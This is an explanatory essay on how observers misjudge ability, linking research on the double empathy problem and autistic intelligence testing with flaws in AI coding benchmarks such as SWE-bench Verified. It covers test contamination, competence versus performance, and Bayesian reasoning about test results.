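# Misreading unfamiliar cognition when testing what AI systems understand

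## What it means to misread a mind

Misreading a mind means drawing the wrong conclusion about what a person or an AI system can do from how they behave on a test, in a classroom or in conversation. An observer may conclude that an ability is missing because the test or their own expectations hid it, or credit an ability that is not there because the answers were fluent or the questions familiar. Autism researchers have studied the first mistake for more than a decade, largely under the heading of the double empathy problem, and people who test AI systems now encounter both.

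Damian Milton, the British sociologist who named the double empathy problem, often illustrates his talks with his own school reports. In July 1982, when he was about nine, a maths teacher gave him an A for mental arithmetic and wrote that new methods gave him little difficulty. In the autumn of 1987, a form teacher wrote that he did not appear to be "very bright". *Becoming Autistic* (Milton, 2019) includes both remarks, along with a road accident in December 1984 whose traumatic effects Milton stresses. Within a year, marks that had mostly been Bs and Cs fell to Ds and Es. His teachers saw a real change, and nobody can now say how much of it came from the accident and how much from being an undiagnosed autistic boy in that school. But the form teacher was wrong to infer low intelligence from unfinished work. Earlier in 1987, a teacher whom Milton calls Mrs. Socrates had written that he always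 produced good work when he was present.

The AI case comes from SWE-bench Verified, a coding test of 500 problems taken from real bug reports in open-source software. A model receives the report and the unrepaired code, writes a change, and passes if a hidden set of automatic checks runs without error. One problem was to make a diagram tool read the type annotations in Python code. The hidden checks start by importing a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the report. A model could repair the tool properly but give its function another name, and it would fail before the checks tested the repair.

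OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes this problem as one of many. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found that 59.4% had serious faults in their checks or description. The share for the whole test is presumably lower, since they reviewed only problems the model tended to fail. OpenAI has an obvious interest in attributing its models' failures to the test, but the same audit also found undeserved successes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors thought almost impossible to solve from the description. In its written reasoning on one of them, it mentioned a parameter that the hidden checks required but the description omitted, and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. The model had evidently seen the fix in its training data, a problem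 evaluators call contamination. OpenAI recommended a successor test, but withdrew the recommendation when its later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the new test's tasks were broken. Some had checks that were too strict, and others had checks so thin that an incomplete fix could pass.

The cases of the form teacher and the coding test both involve an error of evaluation. Comparing them does not imply that autistic people are like machines, a suggestion with a history in writing about autism. In *Autism and the 'double empathy problem'*, Milton, Waldock and Keates (2023) recall that Hans Asperger used a "machine-like" metaphor for autistic people, and they count it among the ideas that made autism seem simply a lack of social capacity.

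### The deficit view and Milton's reply

The most influential version of that idea says that autistic people lack, or are slow to develop, a theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want or feel. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985) tested this with two dolls in *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to her own box. When Sally returns, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for the marble. The child passes by pointing to the basket, where Sally mistakenly believes the marble is, and fails by pointing to its real location. Twenty-three of 27 non-autistic preschoolers passed, as did 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome. Sixteen of the 20 autistic children failed, although on average they were older than the other children and had higher mental ages.

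Every child also correctly answered two control questions, one about where the marble was now and one about where it had been at the start, so forgetting the story cannot explain the failures. The results of the children with Down's syndrome count against general intellectual disability as the cause. Baron-Cohen and colleagues concluded that autistic children as a group fail to employ a theory of mind, and explained this as an inability to represent mental states. The result supports that explanation only if nothing else about the question made it hard for these children in particular. The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind* describes the natural check, a second task that is just as difficult but doesn't involve anyone's thoughts. Debbie Zaitchik devised such a task in 1990 by asking children what an out-of-date photograph would show. Researchers still dispute what such tasks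 measure.

Baron-Cohen later named the supposed deficit "mindblindness". By 2003 he thought that autistic people had an impaired ability to infer what someone feels, but an intact capacity to respond with feeling once the situation is clear.

Milton (2012), in *On the ontological status of autism*, answered that the failure has two sides. He defined the double empathy problem as a "disjuncture in reciprocity" between two people of different dispositions, in which each misjudges what the other means. The disjuncture grows as their ways of perceiving the social world diverge. Because both people have the problem, it is "not a singular problem located in any one person". Autistic people experience such breakdowns routinely, while non-autistic people find them unusual and jarring. A non-autistic person can also relieve the discomfort by deciding that the other person lacks something, and rarely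 has a practical reason to look further.

John Elder Robison's memoir *Look Me in the Eye*, in an excerpt that Glendale Community College reproduces, gives an idea of what Milton meant. When Robison was a boy, adults confidently misread his mind, telling him he looked like a criminal because he would not meet their eyes. He looked away because what he saw distracted him from speaking, and he still does.

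Milton grants in his 2012 paper that autistic people often lack insight into non-autistic perceptions and culture, and he calls the difficulty partly biological in origin. In *The 'double empathy problem'*, Milton, Gurbuz and López (2022) say that shared experience gives two autistic people more potential to understand each other, but not that they always will. They also acknowledge that the idea came from personal experience, anecdotal accounts and limited qualitative data. The 2012 paper is five pages long and reports no measurements. It draws on sociology, including Harold Garfinkel's work on how people construct a shared social reality, and on autistic writers such as Jim Sinclair, who had described the problem as mutual in 1993.

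These origins leave much of the concept undefined. In *The double empathy problem*, published in *Psychological Review*, Livingston and colleagues (2024) call it poorly conceptualised and find that researchers conflate it with many other concepts. *In defense of the double empathy problem hypothesis* replied in the same journal. According to *Double Empathy On Stage* (2026), on the advocacy site Thinking Person's Guide to Autism, Milton responded that the idea began as sociological theory, not psychological science, and agreed that it needs refining.

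Milton, Waldock and Keates make an argument that does not depend on the finer definitions. If the deficit belonged to autistic people alone, non-autistic people should understand them easily, yet more books and conferences appear every year to explain the "enigma" of autism. This is a fair answer to anyone who attributes the whole failure to one side. It does not show that the deficit reported in 1985 is unreal, because both people can contribute to a misunderstanding, and one can contribute more than the other. Measuring each side's contribution requires experiments in which each tries to read the other.

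### Competence and performance

Psychologists have a standard distinction between what someone can do, called competence, and what they do on a given day, called performance. Noam Chomsky drew it in 1965. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, restate it in terms that fit machines as well as people. Performance is how closely behaviour matches the standard of success on a task, and competence is the capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Either can occur without the other, so a test has four possible outcomes: passing or failing, with or without competence.

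| | Has the capacity | Lacks the capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Knows the subject and answers correctly | Cheats, or saw the questions beforehand |
| Fails | Knows the subject but panics | Does not know the subject and answers wrongly |

The examiner sees which row a student is in and has to infer the column. Treating the panicking student as ignorant is an underestimation error, in which the examiner concludes that a capacity is absent when the test, the format or the judge caused the failure. Treating the cheat as knowledgeable is an overestimation error, in which the examiner concludes that a capacity is present when familiar material or a fluent style produced the success. An auxiliary task demand is anything a test requires beyond the capacity its makers want to measure. Guessing the name `get_annotation` was one. Mental arithmetic is another when the examiner wants to know whether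 a student can do the mathematics at all, and allowing pen and paper removes it.

Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers apply this distinction to both the successes and failures of people, but only to the successes of language models. When a model succeeds, researchers look for tricks that might explain it, but they take a failure as proof that the model lacks the ability. Millière and Rathkopf see this asymmetry as a sign of anthropocentric bias, the habit of holding a non-human system to human standards without justifying them. They suspect the asymmetry grew from a reasonable wish not to be fooled by machines. OpenAI's audit, which examined failed problems one at a time, suggests that practice has begun to change.

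Here, "understanding" means a capacity that holds up when the form of the question changes and when the cases are new. For example, a system understands addition if it has learned a general method, even one no human uses, but not if it has only stored a table of sums, because it could not work out a sum missing from the table. A test of this kind of understanding cannot settle whether a system is conscious.

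### How a large language model arrives at an answer

A large language model (LLM) is a network with a vast number of adjustable numerical settings. Developers first train it on enormous amounts of text, divided into tokens (words or pieces of words). The network predicts each token from the ones before it, and an automatic procedure then adjusts the settings slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Developers usually train the model further, and may use worked examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever tends to produce answers that a program can verify, as in mathematics.

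At each step the network produces a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying these along a sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence:

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Here each w is a token, and the bar means "given the tokens before it". An evaluator can use this formula to test a model without asking it a question. A model that tracks grammar should give "Every child has studied" a higher probability than "Every child have studied". The evaluator could instead write a prompt, which is the text a model receives as input, asking which sentence is better. According to Millière and Rathkopf, Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank found that the two methods give different results and that comparing probabilities often makes the models look better. Judging a sentence requires a further skill beyond sensitivity to its grammar.

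To write an answer, the software picks a token using the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. A model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, a practice known as chain of thought, can therefore use its intermediate working as input. An immediate answer has to come from a single pass through the network, and William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal have shown mathematically that the usual kind of network, the transformer, cannot solve many step-by-step problems in one pass. Developers now train "reasoning models" to write out their working at length, and the evaluator can set how much they may write. A model can fail a problem under a short limit but solve it under a longer one.

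### How much one result should count

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, puts a size on the two errors. All the numbers that follow are invented. Suppose an evaluator starts with a probability of 0.5 that a system is competent. The test is an awkward one: a competent system fails it 40% of the time and an incompetent system 95% of the time. The system fails. Then

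P(competent | fail) = (0.5 × 0.40) / (0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.30

A system that fails the awkward test still has a 30% chance of being competent. If the test were clean enough that a competent system failed only 5% of the time, the same calculation would give 5%. A competent system passes the awkward test 60% of the time, but how strongly a pass indicates competence also depends on how often an incompetent system passes.

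| Result | Rate if competent | Rate if incompetent | Chance of competence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails awkward test | 40% | 95% | about 30% |
| Fails clean test | 5% | 95% | 5% |
| Passes, unfamiliar items | 60% | 5% | about 92% |
| Passes, familiar items | 60% | 50% | about 55% |

In the last row, a pass raises the evaluator's estimate only from 50% to 55%, which hardly justifies running the test. The starting estimate also matters: after a failure on the awkward test, an evaluator who began at 90% would still put competence at about 79%, while one who began at 20% would put it below 10%, so two people can apply the rule correctly to the same result and still disagree. Repeating the test helps less than it seems to. Two independent failures on the awkward test would lower the chance of competence from 50% to about 15%, but if the same obstacle causes both failures, they are not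 independent, and the second adds almost no evidence.

The rates in the middle columns depend on both the test and the kind of test-taker, so they have to be measured for each kind. The 1985 experiment measured how often non-autistic preschoolers and children with Down's syndrome fail the marble question. It did not measure how often autistic children who have a theory of mind would fail it, and the conclusion about capacity depends on that rate being low.

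## Experiments on autistic and non-autistic people understanding each other

### Reading the other group

In the marble test of 1985, non-autistic researchers wrote the story and autistic children had to interpret it. Many later tests also asked autistic people to interpret material made by non-autistic people, including a popular one that uses short silent films of two moving triangles. Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel introduced such films in 1944, and most viewers see characters with intentions. They might say, for example, that one triangle is teasing the other. Autistic viewers tend to mention mental states less often, or to choose a different word from the one the film's maker had in mind. Researchers took this as evidence of a deficit in theory of mind.

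A viewer's score on this test measures agreement with the animation's maker, and in earlier studies the makers were non-autistic. In 2016 Edey and colleagues ran the test with both autistic and non-autistic makers. *Kinematics and observer-animator kinematic similarity predict mental state attribution* (Schuster, Fraser and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure. Autistic and non-autistic adults used magnetic levers to move two triangles around an enclosure, acting out words such as "mocking" and "surprising". Each group then interpreted animations made by both groups. Non-autistic viewers read the animations by non-autistic people well but had trouble with those by autistic people. Autistic viewers struggled with the animations by non-autistic people, as in earlier research, but did no better with those by other autistic people.

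An experiment with both autistic and non-autistic makers and viewers of animations can distinguish between explanations that a one-way test cannot. If autistic people are bad at reading minds in general, autistic viewers should score lower whoever made the animation. If the problem is a mismatch between the groups, each group should do best with animations made by its own members. A third possibility is that autistic people's animations vary more from one maker to the next, which would make them harder for everyone to interpret. Edey's result only partly fits the mismatch explanation, because only the non-autistic viewers did better with their own group's animations.

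Edey and colleagues proposed an explanation for why autistic viewers had no similar advantage with autistic animations. The autistic makers moved the triangles more jerkily, with sharper changes of speed, and varied more among themselves. If people interpret a movement by comparing it with how they would make it, a non-autistic viewer would usually find a good match in the non-autistic animations, while an autistic viewer would seldom find one in either group's. In 2021, Schuster and colleagues tested whether people interpret movements this way, but did not compare autistic and non-autistic people. They had 51 members of the public make animations on a touchscreen and 37 others watch a selection. Viewers identified an animation more accurately when its jerkiness was close to that of their own version, though mainly when the word was "mocking".

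*A cross-cultural examination of bi-directional mentalising in autistic and non-autistic adults* (Schuster, Okamoto and colleagues, 2025) then ran Edey's experiment in two countries, with 25 autistic and 24 non-autistic adults in the UK and 25 autistic and 23 non-autistic adults in Japan. Each person acted out six words on a tablet. Three of the words (arguing, surprising and teasing) involve one character influencing the other's thoughts or feelings, and the other three (following, searching and dancing) do not. Some months later, each person watched 144 animations and rated from 0 to 100 how likely each of the six words was to be the intended one. The score was the rating for the right word minus the average rating for the other five.

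The pattern appeared in the UK but not in Japan. British non-autistic viewers scored about 7 points lower on autistic people's animations of the three mental words than on their own group's. The 95% credible interval, the range that has a 95% probability of containing the true difference under the model, ran from 15.6 points lower to 1.4 points higher, so this first analysis left a small chance of no difference. A fuller analysis with all six words estimated the gap at 8.6 points, with an interval that excluded zero. Among Japanese non-autistic viewers, the difference was 0.2 points, but the interval extended about 9 points in either direction, so the study could have missed a gap in Japan as large as the British one.

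Even the British result fits poorly with a failure to read minds. The gap was about as large for animations of following, searching and dancing, which do not require viewers to read mental states. Autistic viewers also scored somewhat lower on autistic people's animations, by about 4 points with a wide margin of error, and their drop was not distinguishable from that of non-autistic viewers. This would be expected if some of the autistic makers' animations were hard for everybody. The movement data also fit this explanation. Autistic makers were no jerkier than others on average, but they varied more among themselves only in the UK.

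Schuster and colleagues read the British result as support for a two-way mismatch. They suspect the test doesn't work well across cultures, partly because Japanese autistic viewers outscored both British groups. Japanese culture may give people more practice at seeing characters in objects, for instance through anime, and autistic people in Japan may have imitated the movements they expected from others. No one has tested these explanations yet.

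*Do you feel me?* (Cheang, Skjevling and colleagues, 2024) summarises an experiment by Sheppard and colleagues (2016), who showed non-autistic viewers muted videos of autistic and non-autistic people reacting to one of four situations, such as hearing a joke or receiving compliments. The viewers had to say which situation had produced the reaction, and they found this harder with the autistic people. They rated the autistic people as equally expressive in three of the four situations, so inexpressive faces do not explain the difficulty. In another experiment the paper describes, non-autistic viewers had more trouble recognising emotions in photographs of autistic faces than of non-autistic ones, and autistic viewers found the autistic faces just as hard to read as non-autistic viewers did.

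Cheang and colleagues analysed responses from 81 people from the general population, who watched ten clips of narrators recalling a happy, sad, frightening, infuriating or neutral event. Viewers rated the intensity of the narrator's emotion from moment to moment, and the researchers correlated these ratings with the narrator's own. For happy events, the average correlation was 0.87 with non-autistic narrators and 0.78 with autistic ones. For sad events, it was 0.91 and 0.86 respectively. There was no reliable difference for anger, fear or neutral events, and viewers named the emotion equally well for both groups of narrators.

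However, the experiment used only two autistic and two non-autistic narrators. Its ten clips covered five emotions and two kinds of narrator, with one clip for each combination, so the result for happiness compares one autistic person's story with one non-autistic person's. The difference could easily reflect the two individuals rather than their neurotypes, the term researchers use for broad kinds of cognitive makeup such as autistic and non-autistic. Like Sheppard's, the experiment also tested understanding in only one direction. It can show that non-autistic people understand some autistic people less accurately, but not that other autistic people would understand them better.

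### First impressions

The evidence about whether people like each other is much stronger than the evidence about whether they understand each other. *Neurotypical Peers are Less Willing to Interact with Those with Autism* (Sasson, Faso and colleagues, 2017) reports three experiments that separate research groups designed independently. In the largest, 20 autistic and 20 non-autistic adults of similar age and IQ recorded a mock audition for a reality show. The researchers took ten seconds from each recording and prepared five versions: video with sound, sound alone, video alone, a single still and a written transcript. They didn't mention autism to the 214 students who served as raters, each of whom rated all 40 people in one version only, on ten scales from 0 to 3.

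On average, the students gave the autistic adults 1.46 and the non-autistic adults 1.76. The autistic adults got lower ratings in every version except the transcript. The gap appeared even with a still photograph, and adding movement and a voice did not widen it. The largest difference by far, almost three standard deviations, was in awkwardness. The students were also less inclined to talk to the autistic adults or spend time with them, but did not rate them as less intelligent or less trustworthy.

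The other two experiments used different material and had similar results. In one, 37 students looked at stills of 12 autistic and 16 non-autistic adults. An experimenter had captured the stills with camera glasses during a casual conversation. The students rated the autistic adults less favourably from the first image, and seeing ten different images of a person did not change their opinion. In the other, 98 adults watched clips, two to four seconds long, of seven autistic and seven non-autistic boys retelling a story. They judged the autistic boys more awkward and less likely to have many friends.

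Sasson and colleagues concluded that people react to "style, not substance", since the gap vanished when only the words were left. In a later study of children, it did not vanish. For *Negative first impression judgements of autistic children by non-autistic adults* (2023), Boucher, Lukacs and colleagues made the same five versions from interviews in which 15 autistic and 15 non-autistic children aged 6 to 11 talked about their favourite things. The 346 student raters preferred the non-autistic children in the recordings and also in the transcripts, where they found the autistic children more awkward, less likeable and less trustworthy. Only the stills showed no gap, perhaps because the researchers had used the first frame in which a child's head was up and eyes were open, which removed any sign of looking away.

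Part of the disagreement over transcripts may come from the statistics. Sasson and colleagues compared 20 speakers with 20 speakers, so they could have missed a modest difference. Boucher and colleagues compared each rater's average for the autistic children with the same rater's average for the others. This test is more sensitive, but it doesn't allow for chance in which 30 children were chosen. Other students would probably rate these children the same way, but it is less certain that other autistic children would get the same ratings. The material also differed, because Boucher's transcripts kept every "umm", false start and mispronunciation, and so preserved much of the children's speaking style. Still, voice and face clearly mattered in the 2017 experiment, where the autistic adults' average rose from 1.36 with the full video to 1.59 with the transcript.

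McGuinness, Abbot-Smith and Gambi (2024), in *Seeing it in others versus doing it yourself*, mention another study in which children aged six to nine were less keen to befriend autistic children, even when judging them from transcripts of their speech. Their own experiment tested two conversational habits that might contribute to this. They played scripted conversations between actors to 36 autistic and 36 non-autistic children aged 9 to 13, who rated a speaker from 0 to 100 on questions such as whether they would enjoy chatting to her. The average rating was 74 for speakers who answered promptly and on topic, 62 for those who paused for three seconds before each reply, and 42 for those who gave off-topic replies.

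The autistic children disliked both habits as much as the others did. Yet in conversation with the experimenter, 9% of their replies were off topic, compared with 3% for the non-autistic children. Their dislike is evidence against the idea that autistic people prefer an autistic way of talking, at least at that age and for these two habits. McGuinness and colleagues also cite a study in which autistic adolescents, like their non-autistic peers, gave autistic speakers lower ratings. Autistic adults may treat such impressions differently. In another study they cite, autistic and non-autistic adults gave similar ratings of autistic speakers' traits, but the autistic adults' ratings were unrelated to whether they wanted to meet the speaker again.

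Ratings of awkwardness are hard to call mistaken because awkwardness depends partly on the observer. Ratings of intelligence are easier to check because they can be compared with test scores. In *Non-autistic observers both detect and demonstrate the double empathy problem*, Jones, Botha and colleagues (2023) showed 102 non-autistic students five-minute conversations between men who had just met. The autistic and non-autistic men had nearly the same estimated IQ, about 110 and 112 on a reading test, but the students rated the autistic men as less intelligent by roughly a quarter of a point on a four-point scale. This is a fairly clear case of underestimation, although the 2017 study, which used ten-second clips, did not find it.

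Fourteen of the conversations were between two non-autistic men, 16 were between two autistic men, and 13 were between an autistic man and a non-autistic man. The students rated the mixed conversations less smooth than the non-autistic ones, with averages of 4.60 and 5.13 on a scale from 1 to 8. Conversations between two autistic men averaged 4.72, which is not reliably different from either. The paper's title therefore slightly overstates the result, because the students did not clearly distinguish mixed conversations from autistic ones. They rated the autistic men as more awkward and less likeable whoever their partner was. The men's partners thought better of them than the students did, and this difference was larger for the autistic men.

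### Passing information down a line

Researchers have used diffusion chains to test whether a message gets through, which impressions do not show. The method comes from the study of cultural learning and is a controlled version of the party game Telephone, or Chinese whispers. An experimenter tells a story to the first person, who retells it to the second, and so on. The researchers count how many of the story's details remain at each step. They then compare how much is lost in chains of autistic people, chains of non-autistic people and chains that alternate between the two.

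Crompton and colleagues published the first such comparison in 2020, with 72 people in nine chains of eight, where each person retold a story to the next. Autistic chains preserved the story as well as non-autistic chains did, and mixed chains lost more of it. The study became one of the main pieces of experimental evidence for the double empathy problem, because a deficit in autistic people should have made the all-autistic chains the worst. But people in a chain can only pass on what they have heard, so one poor retelling near the start lowers every later score. The 72 people were therefore closer to nine observations, three for each kind of chain, which weakens the evidence.

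Crompton also led a much larger repeat, *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (Crompton, Foster and colleagues, 2025). The team wrote down its predictions and analysis in advance, and the journal accepted the plan before seeing any results. They tested 311 adults in Edinburgh, Nottingham and Dallas, in 54 chains of up to six people. Each chain passed on a surreal story and, separately, a passage of obscure scientific facts, each scored on 30 details. The team expected the mixed chains to lose more details again, but they did not.

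A non-significant result can mean that a study was too small to detect a difference, so the team also calculated Bayes factors, which compare two models by how probable each makes the data. The data were more probable under a model that ignored the type of chain than under one that included it, by a factor of 7.91 for the story and 125 for the factual passage. Someone who initially considered the two models equally likely would then give the model that ignored chain type a probability of about 89% based on the story, or 99% based on the factual passage. The exact values depend on the software's default assumptions about how large a difference would be, but the evidence from the factual passage is very strong.

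On the fictional story, autistic chains lost details faster than non-autistic chains. The fitted curves imply that between the first and the sixth person, an autistic chain lost between twelve and thirteen details and a non-autistic chain between nine and ten. This is weak evidence of a real difference, because the result was not predicted, only just reached significance (p = 0.042) and did not recur with the factual passage, and the Bayes factor favours leaving chain type out of the model. Still, it leaves the paper's conclusion, that autistic and non-autistic people share information equally well within their own group, slightly less well supported for the story than for the factual passage.

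Wilks, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Visuospatial information transfer and task self-assessment*, used a Rubik's Twist, a toy made of 24 wedges that turn against each other, instead of a story. The first person watched a video of someone folding it into a dog, practised for a minute and demonstrated the result to the next person. Accuracy, measured as the share of wedges in the right place, fell by about 3 percentage points with each step, and the three kinds of chain again did not differ reliably. This was a looser test of communication than the story because people could talk as they worked, and a later participant could improve on the dog they had seen by luck or trial and error.

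| | Story (2020) | Story (2025) | Factual passage (2025) | Puzzle toy (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72 | 311 | the same 311 | 310 |
| Chains | 9 | 54 | the same 54 | 54 |
| Mixed chains against matched chains | lost more | no reliable difference | no reliable difference | no reliable difference |
| Autistic chains against non-autistic chains | no reliable difference | lost details faster | no reliable difference | no reliable difference |

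The same volunteers evidently did all the tasks in the three columns for 2025, since Crompton and colleagues and Wilks and colleagues report identical figures for their 154 autistic participants, including an average age of 28.68. The three failures to find the effect are therefore not independent. If something about that group hid a real effect, it could have done so every time.

Crompton and colleagues suggest several reasons why their result differed from the 2020 one. Their participants varied more in age, gender, ethnicity and IQ, and these differences may have outweighed the effect of neurotype. The participants were also younger, and younger autistic people report more masking, which means hiding autistic traits to fit in. Retelling a passage to a silent or nearly silent listener may also be too simple to produce the misunderstandings of ordinary conversation, though the 2020 experiment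 also used one-way retelling. These explanations are possible, but the team proposed them after seeing the result. If the effect does disappear when participants are more varied, it does not hold for mixed pairs in general.

### Rapport, and telling people about a diagnosis

After each retelling in the same experiments, both people used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how enjoyable, easy, successful, friendly and awkward the meeting had been. The ratings were added up, with awkwardness reversed, to give a rapport score out of 500. In 2020, rapport was higher in matched pairs than in mixed ones. In 2025, Crompton and colleagues found it highest in the non-autistic chains, where storytellers scored it about 36 points higher than storytellers in mixed chains and 33 points higher than those in autistic chains.

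Listeners' rapport scores were 22 points higher in non-autistic chains than in mixed ones and 21 points higher than in autistic ones, though the second difference fell just short of significance. In their discussion, the team write that listeners felt better rapport in both kinds of matched chain than in mixed ones. Their results do not support this, since scores for autistic and mixed chains were less than two points apart. If mixed pairing had caused the discomfort, autistic chains should have scored well above mixed ones.

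About two-thirds of the participants knew whether their chain was autistic, non-autistic or mixed. Listeners who knew rated rapport about 20 points higher than those who did not, and tellers about 18 points higher, though the tellers' difference narrowly missed significance. These differences are around 4% of the scale and are averaged over all the chains, including those where non-autistic people learned only that their partners were non-autistic too. Knowing had no clear effect on how much of the story, the facts or the dog was passed on. McGuinness and colleagues cite more specific evidence from research on first impressions, where disclosing a speaker's diagnosis improved non-autistic people's ratings of autistic speakers but did not change autistic people's ratings.

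Results for groups differ somewhat from those for pairs. Foster, Ackerman and colleagues (2025), in *Rapport in same and mixed neurotype groups of autistic and non-autistic adults*, put 143 adults into 36 groups of four and asked each group to build the tallest tower it could from large Jenga blocks. Thirteen groups were all autistic, ten were all non-autistic, seven had one autistic member and six had one non-autistic member. Participants rated rapport on five sliders. Total rapport did not differ reliably between the four types of group, but on two of the sliders, the all-autistic groups rated the task friendlier and more enjoyable than either kind of mixed group did.

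Foster and colleagues predicted that anyone in the minority, autistic or not, would feel less rapport. The evidence from the total rapport score was too weak to support this. On ease and enjoyment, autistic people's ratings fell as the number of non-autistic people in the group rose, while non-autistic people's ratings stayed much the same whatever the mix. Autistic people therefore seem to feel most of the discomfort, even if both sides help to cause it. However, only six participants were the lone non-autistic person in their group, so the experiment could have missed all but a large effect on them.

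### The dispute over the theory

These experiments illustrate Livingston and colleagues' complaint that researchers conflate double empathy with other things. Researchers have offered all of these as evidence about it: guessing which word a triangle is acting out, tracking changes in someone's happiness, wanting to sit next to a stranger, remembering details of a surreal story and enjoying a game of Jenga. These are different abilities and attitudes, and a person can have one without another. For example, a listener can like a speaker and still misunderstand them.

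Loose definitions also make a theory hard to refute. Schuster and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the idea of a mismatch, acknowledge the criticism that double empathy generates vague predictions. Milton's thesis suggests that two autistic people have more potential to understand each other, but autistic viewers in Schuster and colleagues' British study gained nothing from watching their own group. The team responds that autistic people may differ so much that there are many autistic neurotypes. This may well be true, but it weakens the prediction, because any two autistic people who fail to understand each other could then count as a mismatch too.

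Milton's answer to his critics implies that his idea belongs to sociology. If so, a diffusion chain, in which people retell a story to strangers in a laboratory, was never a fair test of what happens between people over years of school, work and medical appointments. The failed replication would then be little evidence against the theory, but the successful 2020 experiment could not be used to support it either. Crompton and her colleagues took the better course of deriving a definite prediction, publishing it in advance and reporting that it had failed.

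These results weaken the old deficit account, which predicts that autistic people should do worst when they have only each other to rely on. Across the story, the facts and the puzzle toy, the only sign of that is one marginal result for the story. Other evidence gives the account more support. Cheang and colleagues cite a systematic review in which autistic people did significantly worse on theory of mind tasks, with large differences, although critics have found many faults in the studies behind it. An autistic person can have real trouble working out what non-autistic people mean and still pass on information well.

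For now, biased judgement of autistic people's style has much better support than a general breakdown of communication in mixed pairs. Several research groups have found the bias, in adults and in children, with raters who did not know who was autistic. But the raters were mostly North American students, and the speakers were all verbal and had no intellectual disability. The evidence for a general breakdown comes largely from a 2020 experiment with nine chains of people, and a later experiment with 54 chains did not find it. The evidence that non-autistic people misread autistic people's emotions and intentions is between these two in strength. Several small experiments found such misreading, but there is little sign that autistic people read one another any better.

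## What happens when the same people take a different test

Experiments with animations and retold stories compare groups of people, and groups always differ in more than one way. A researcher who suspects the test is at fault can keep the same people and change the test. When someone does badly on one intelligence test and well on another, something in the first may have kept them from showing their ability. But the second test might measure a narrower ability, or someone else might be supplying the answers. Autism researchers have argued about both possibilities for decades.

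### Wechsler and Raven's

The Wechsler scales, the most widely used intelligence tests, consist of ten or more subtests. A child might define words, explain a social rule, copy a pattern with coloured blocks or fill in symbols against the clock. The examiner gives separate spoken instructions for each subtest and combines the results into a full-scale IQ, which has an average of 100. This combined score works for most people because someone who is good at one subtest tends to be good at the others. *The Level and Nature of Autistic Intelligence II* (Soulières, Dawson and colleagues, 2011) argues that the score can mislead when a person lacks one of the specific skills involved, such as typical speech.

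Autistic people's Wechsler scores are often uneven. *Cognitive Profile of Autism and Intellectual Disorder in Wechsler's Scales*, a meta-analysis of 31 studies, found that autistic people without an intellectual disability scored near average on vocabulary and reasoning but lower on working memory and processing speed. Those who also had an intellectual disability scored low in all of these areas.

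Raven's Progressive Matrices is a single test of 60 items. Each item is a grid of geometric designs with a piece missing, and the person picks the piece that fits from several options. The test needs very little explanation, requires no speech and has no time pressure. The later items are still hard, because the person has to work out several rules and apply them together. Psychologists regard the test as the best marker of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems.

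In *The Level and Nature of Autistic Intelligence* (2007), Dawson, Soulières and colleagues compared the two tests in 38 autistic children. On average, the children scored 30 percentile points higher on Raven's than on the Wechsler scales, while non-autistic children showed no such gap. Autistic and non-autistic adults differed in a similar way. A percentile is the percentage of people of the same age who score lower. A rise of 30 percentile points adds about 13 IQ points when it starts at the 50th percentile and about 19 when it starts at the 5th. According to a Macmillan psychology textbook, a third of the autistic children scored above the 90th percentile on Raven's and none did on the Wechsler test. One child scored at the 24th percentile on the Wechsler test and the 94th on Raven's, which correspond to IQs of roughly 89 and 123.

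Researchers knew that autistic people could do very well on single tests, especially Block Design, the Wechsler subtest with coloured blocks. They called these strengths "islets of ability" and treated them as unrelated to general intelligence, or even as side effects of a deficit. On one popular account, autistic people did well at Block Design because they had trouble seeing the pattern as a whole. Soulières and colleagues quote the psychologist Peter Hobson, who held that autistic people lack "the mental flexibility for intelligent thought" whatever their strengths. With this approach, both low and high scores counted as evidence of a deficit. High scores on Raven's were harder to dismiss, because the test requires working out abstract rules, which autistic people supposedly could not do.

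### How large the gap is

Soulières and colleagues then tested people with Asperger syndrome, a diagnosis for autistic people with no early speech delay and an IQ in the normal range. As a group, they do well on verbal subtests and have no particular strength in Block Design. They still showed the gap, which suggests that it doesn't come only from language difficulties or a talent for visual patterns.

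| Average percentile | Wechsler full-scale IQ | Raven's | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 adults with Asperger syndrome | 47 | 74 | 27 |
| 39 non-autistic adults | 69 | 81 | 12 |
| 25 children with Asperger syndrome | 52 | 59 | 7 |
| 27 non-autistic children | 69 | 72 | 3 |

The adults with Asperger syndrome had a larger gap than the non-autistic adults, but the non-autistic adults also did better on Raven's than on the other test, so only about 15 of the 27 points are specific to the diagnosis. Even that figure is uncertain, because elsewhere the paper gives the Asperger adults' average on Raven's as about the 68th percentile, which would reduce their gap to 21 points. One of the two averages is presumably a misprint. The children's gap was not reliably different from that of non-autistic children.

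Other researchers have found smaller gaps. Soulières and colleagues summarise a study of autistic people, people with other diagnoses and people with none, in which only autistic people with a Wechsler IQ below 85 did relatively better on Raven's. The average gap for all the autistic participants was 9 percentile points. People who score low on one test tend to do a little better on the next by chance alone, but this would have raised the scores of low-scoring people with other diagnoses too. A large study of schoolchildren from the general population also found higher scores on Raven's.

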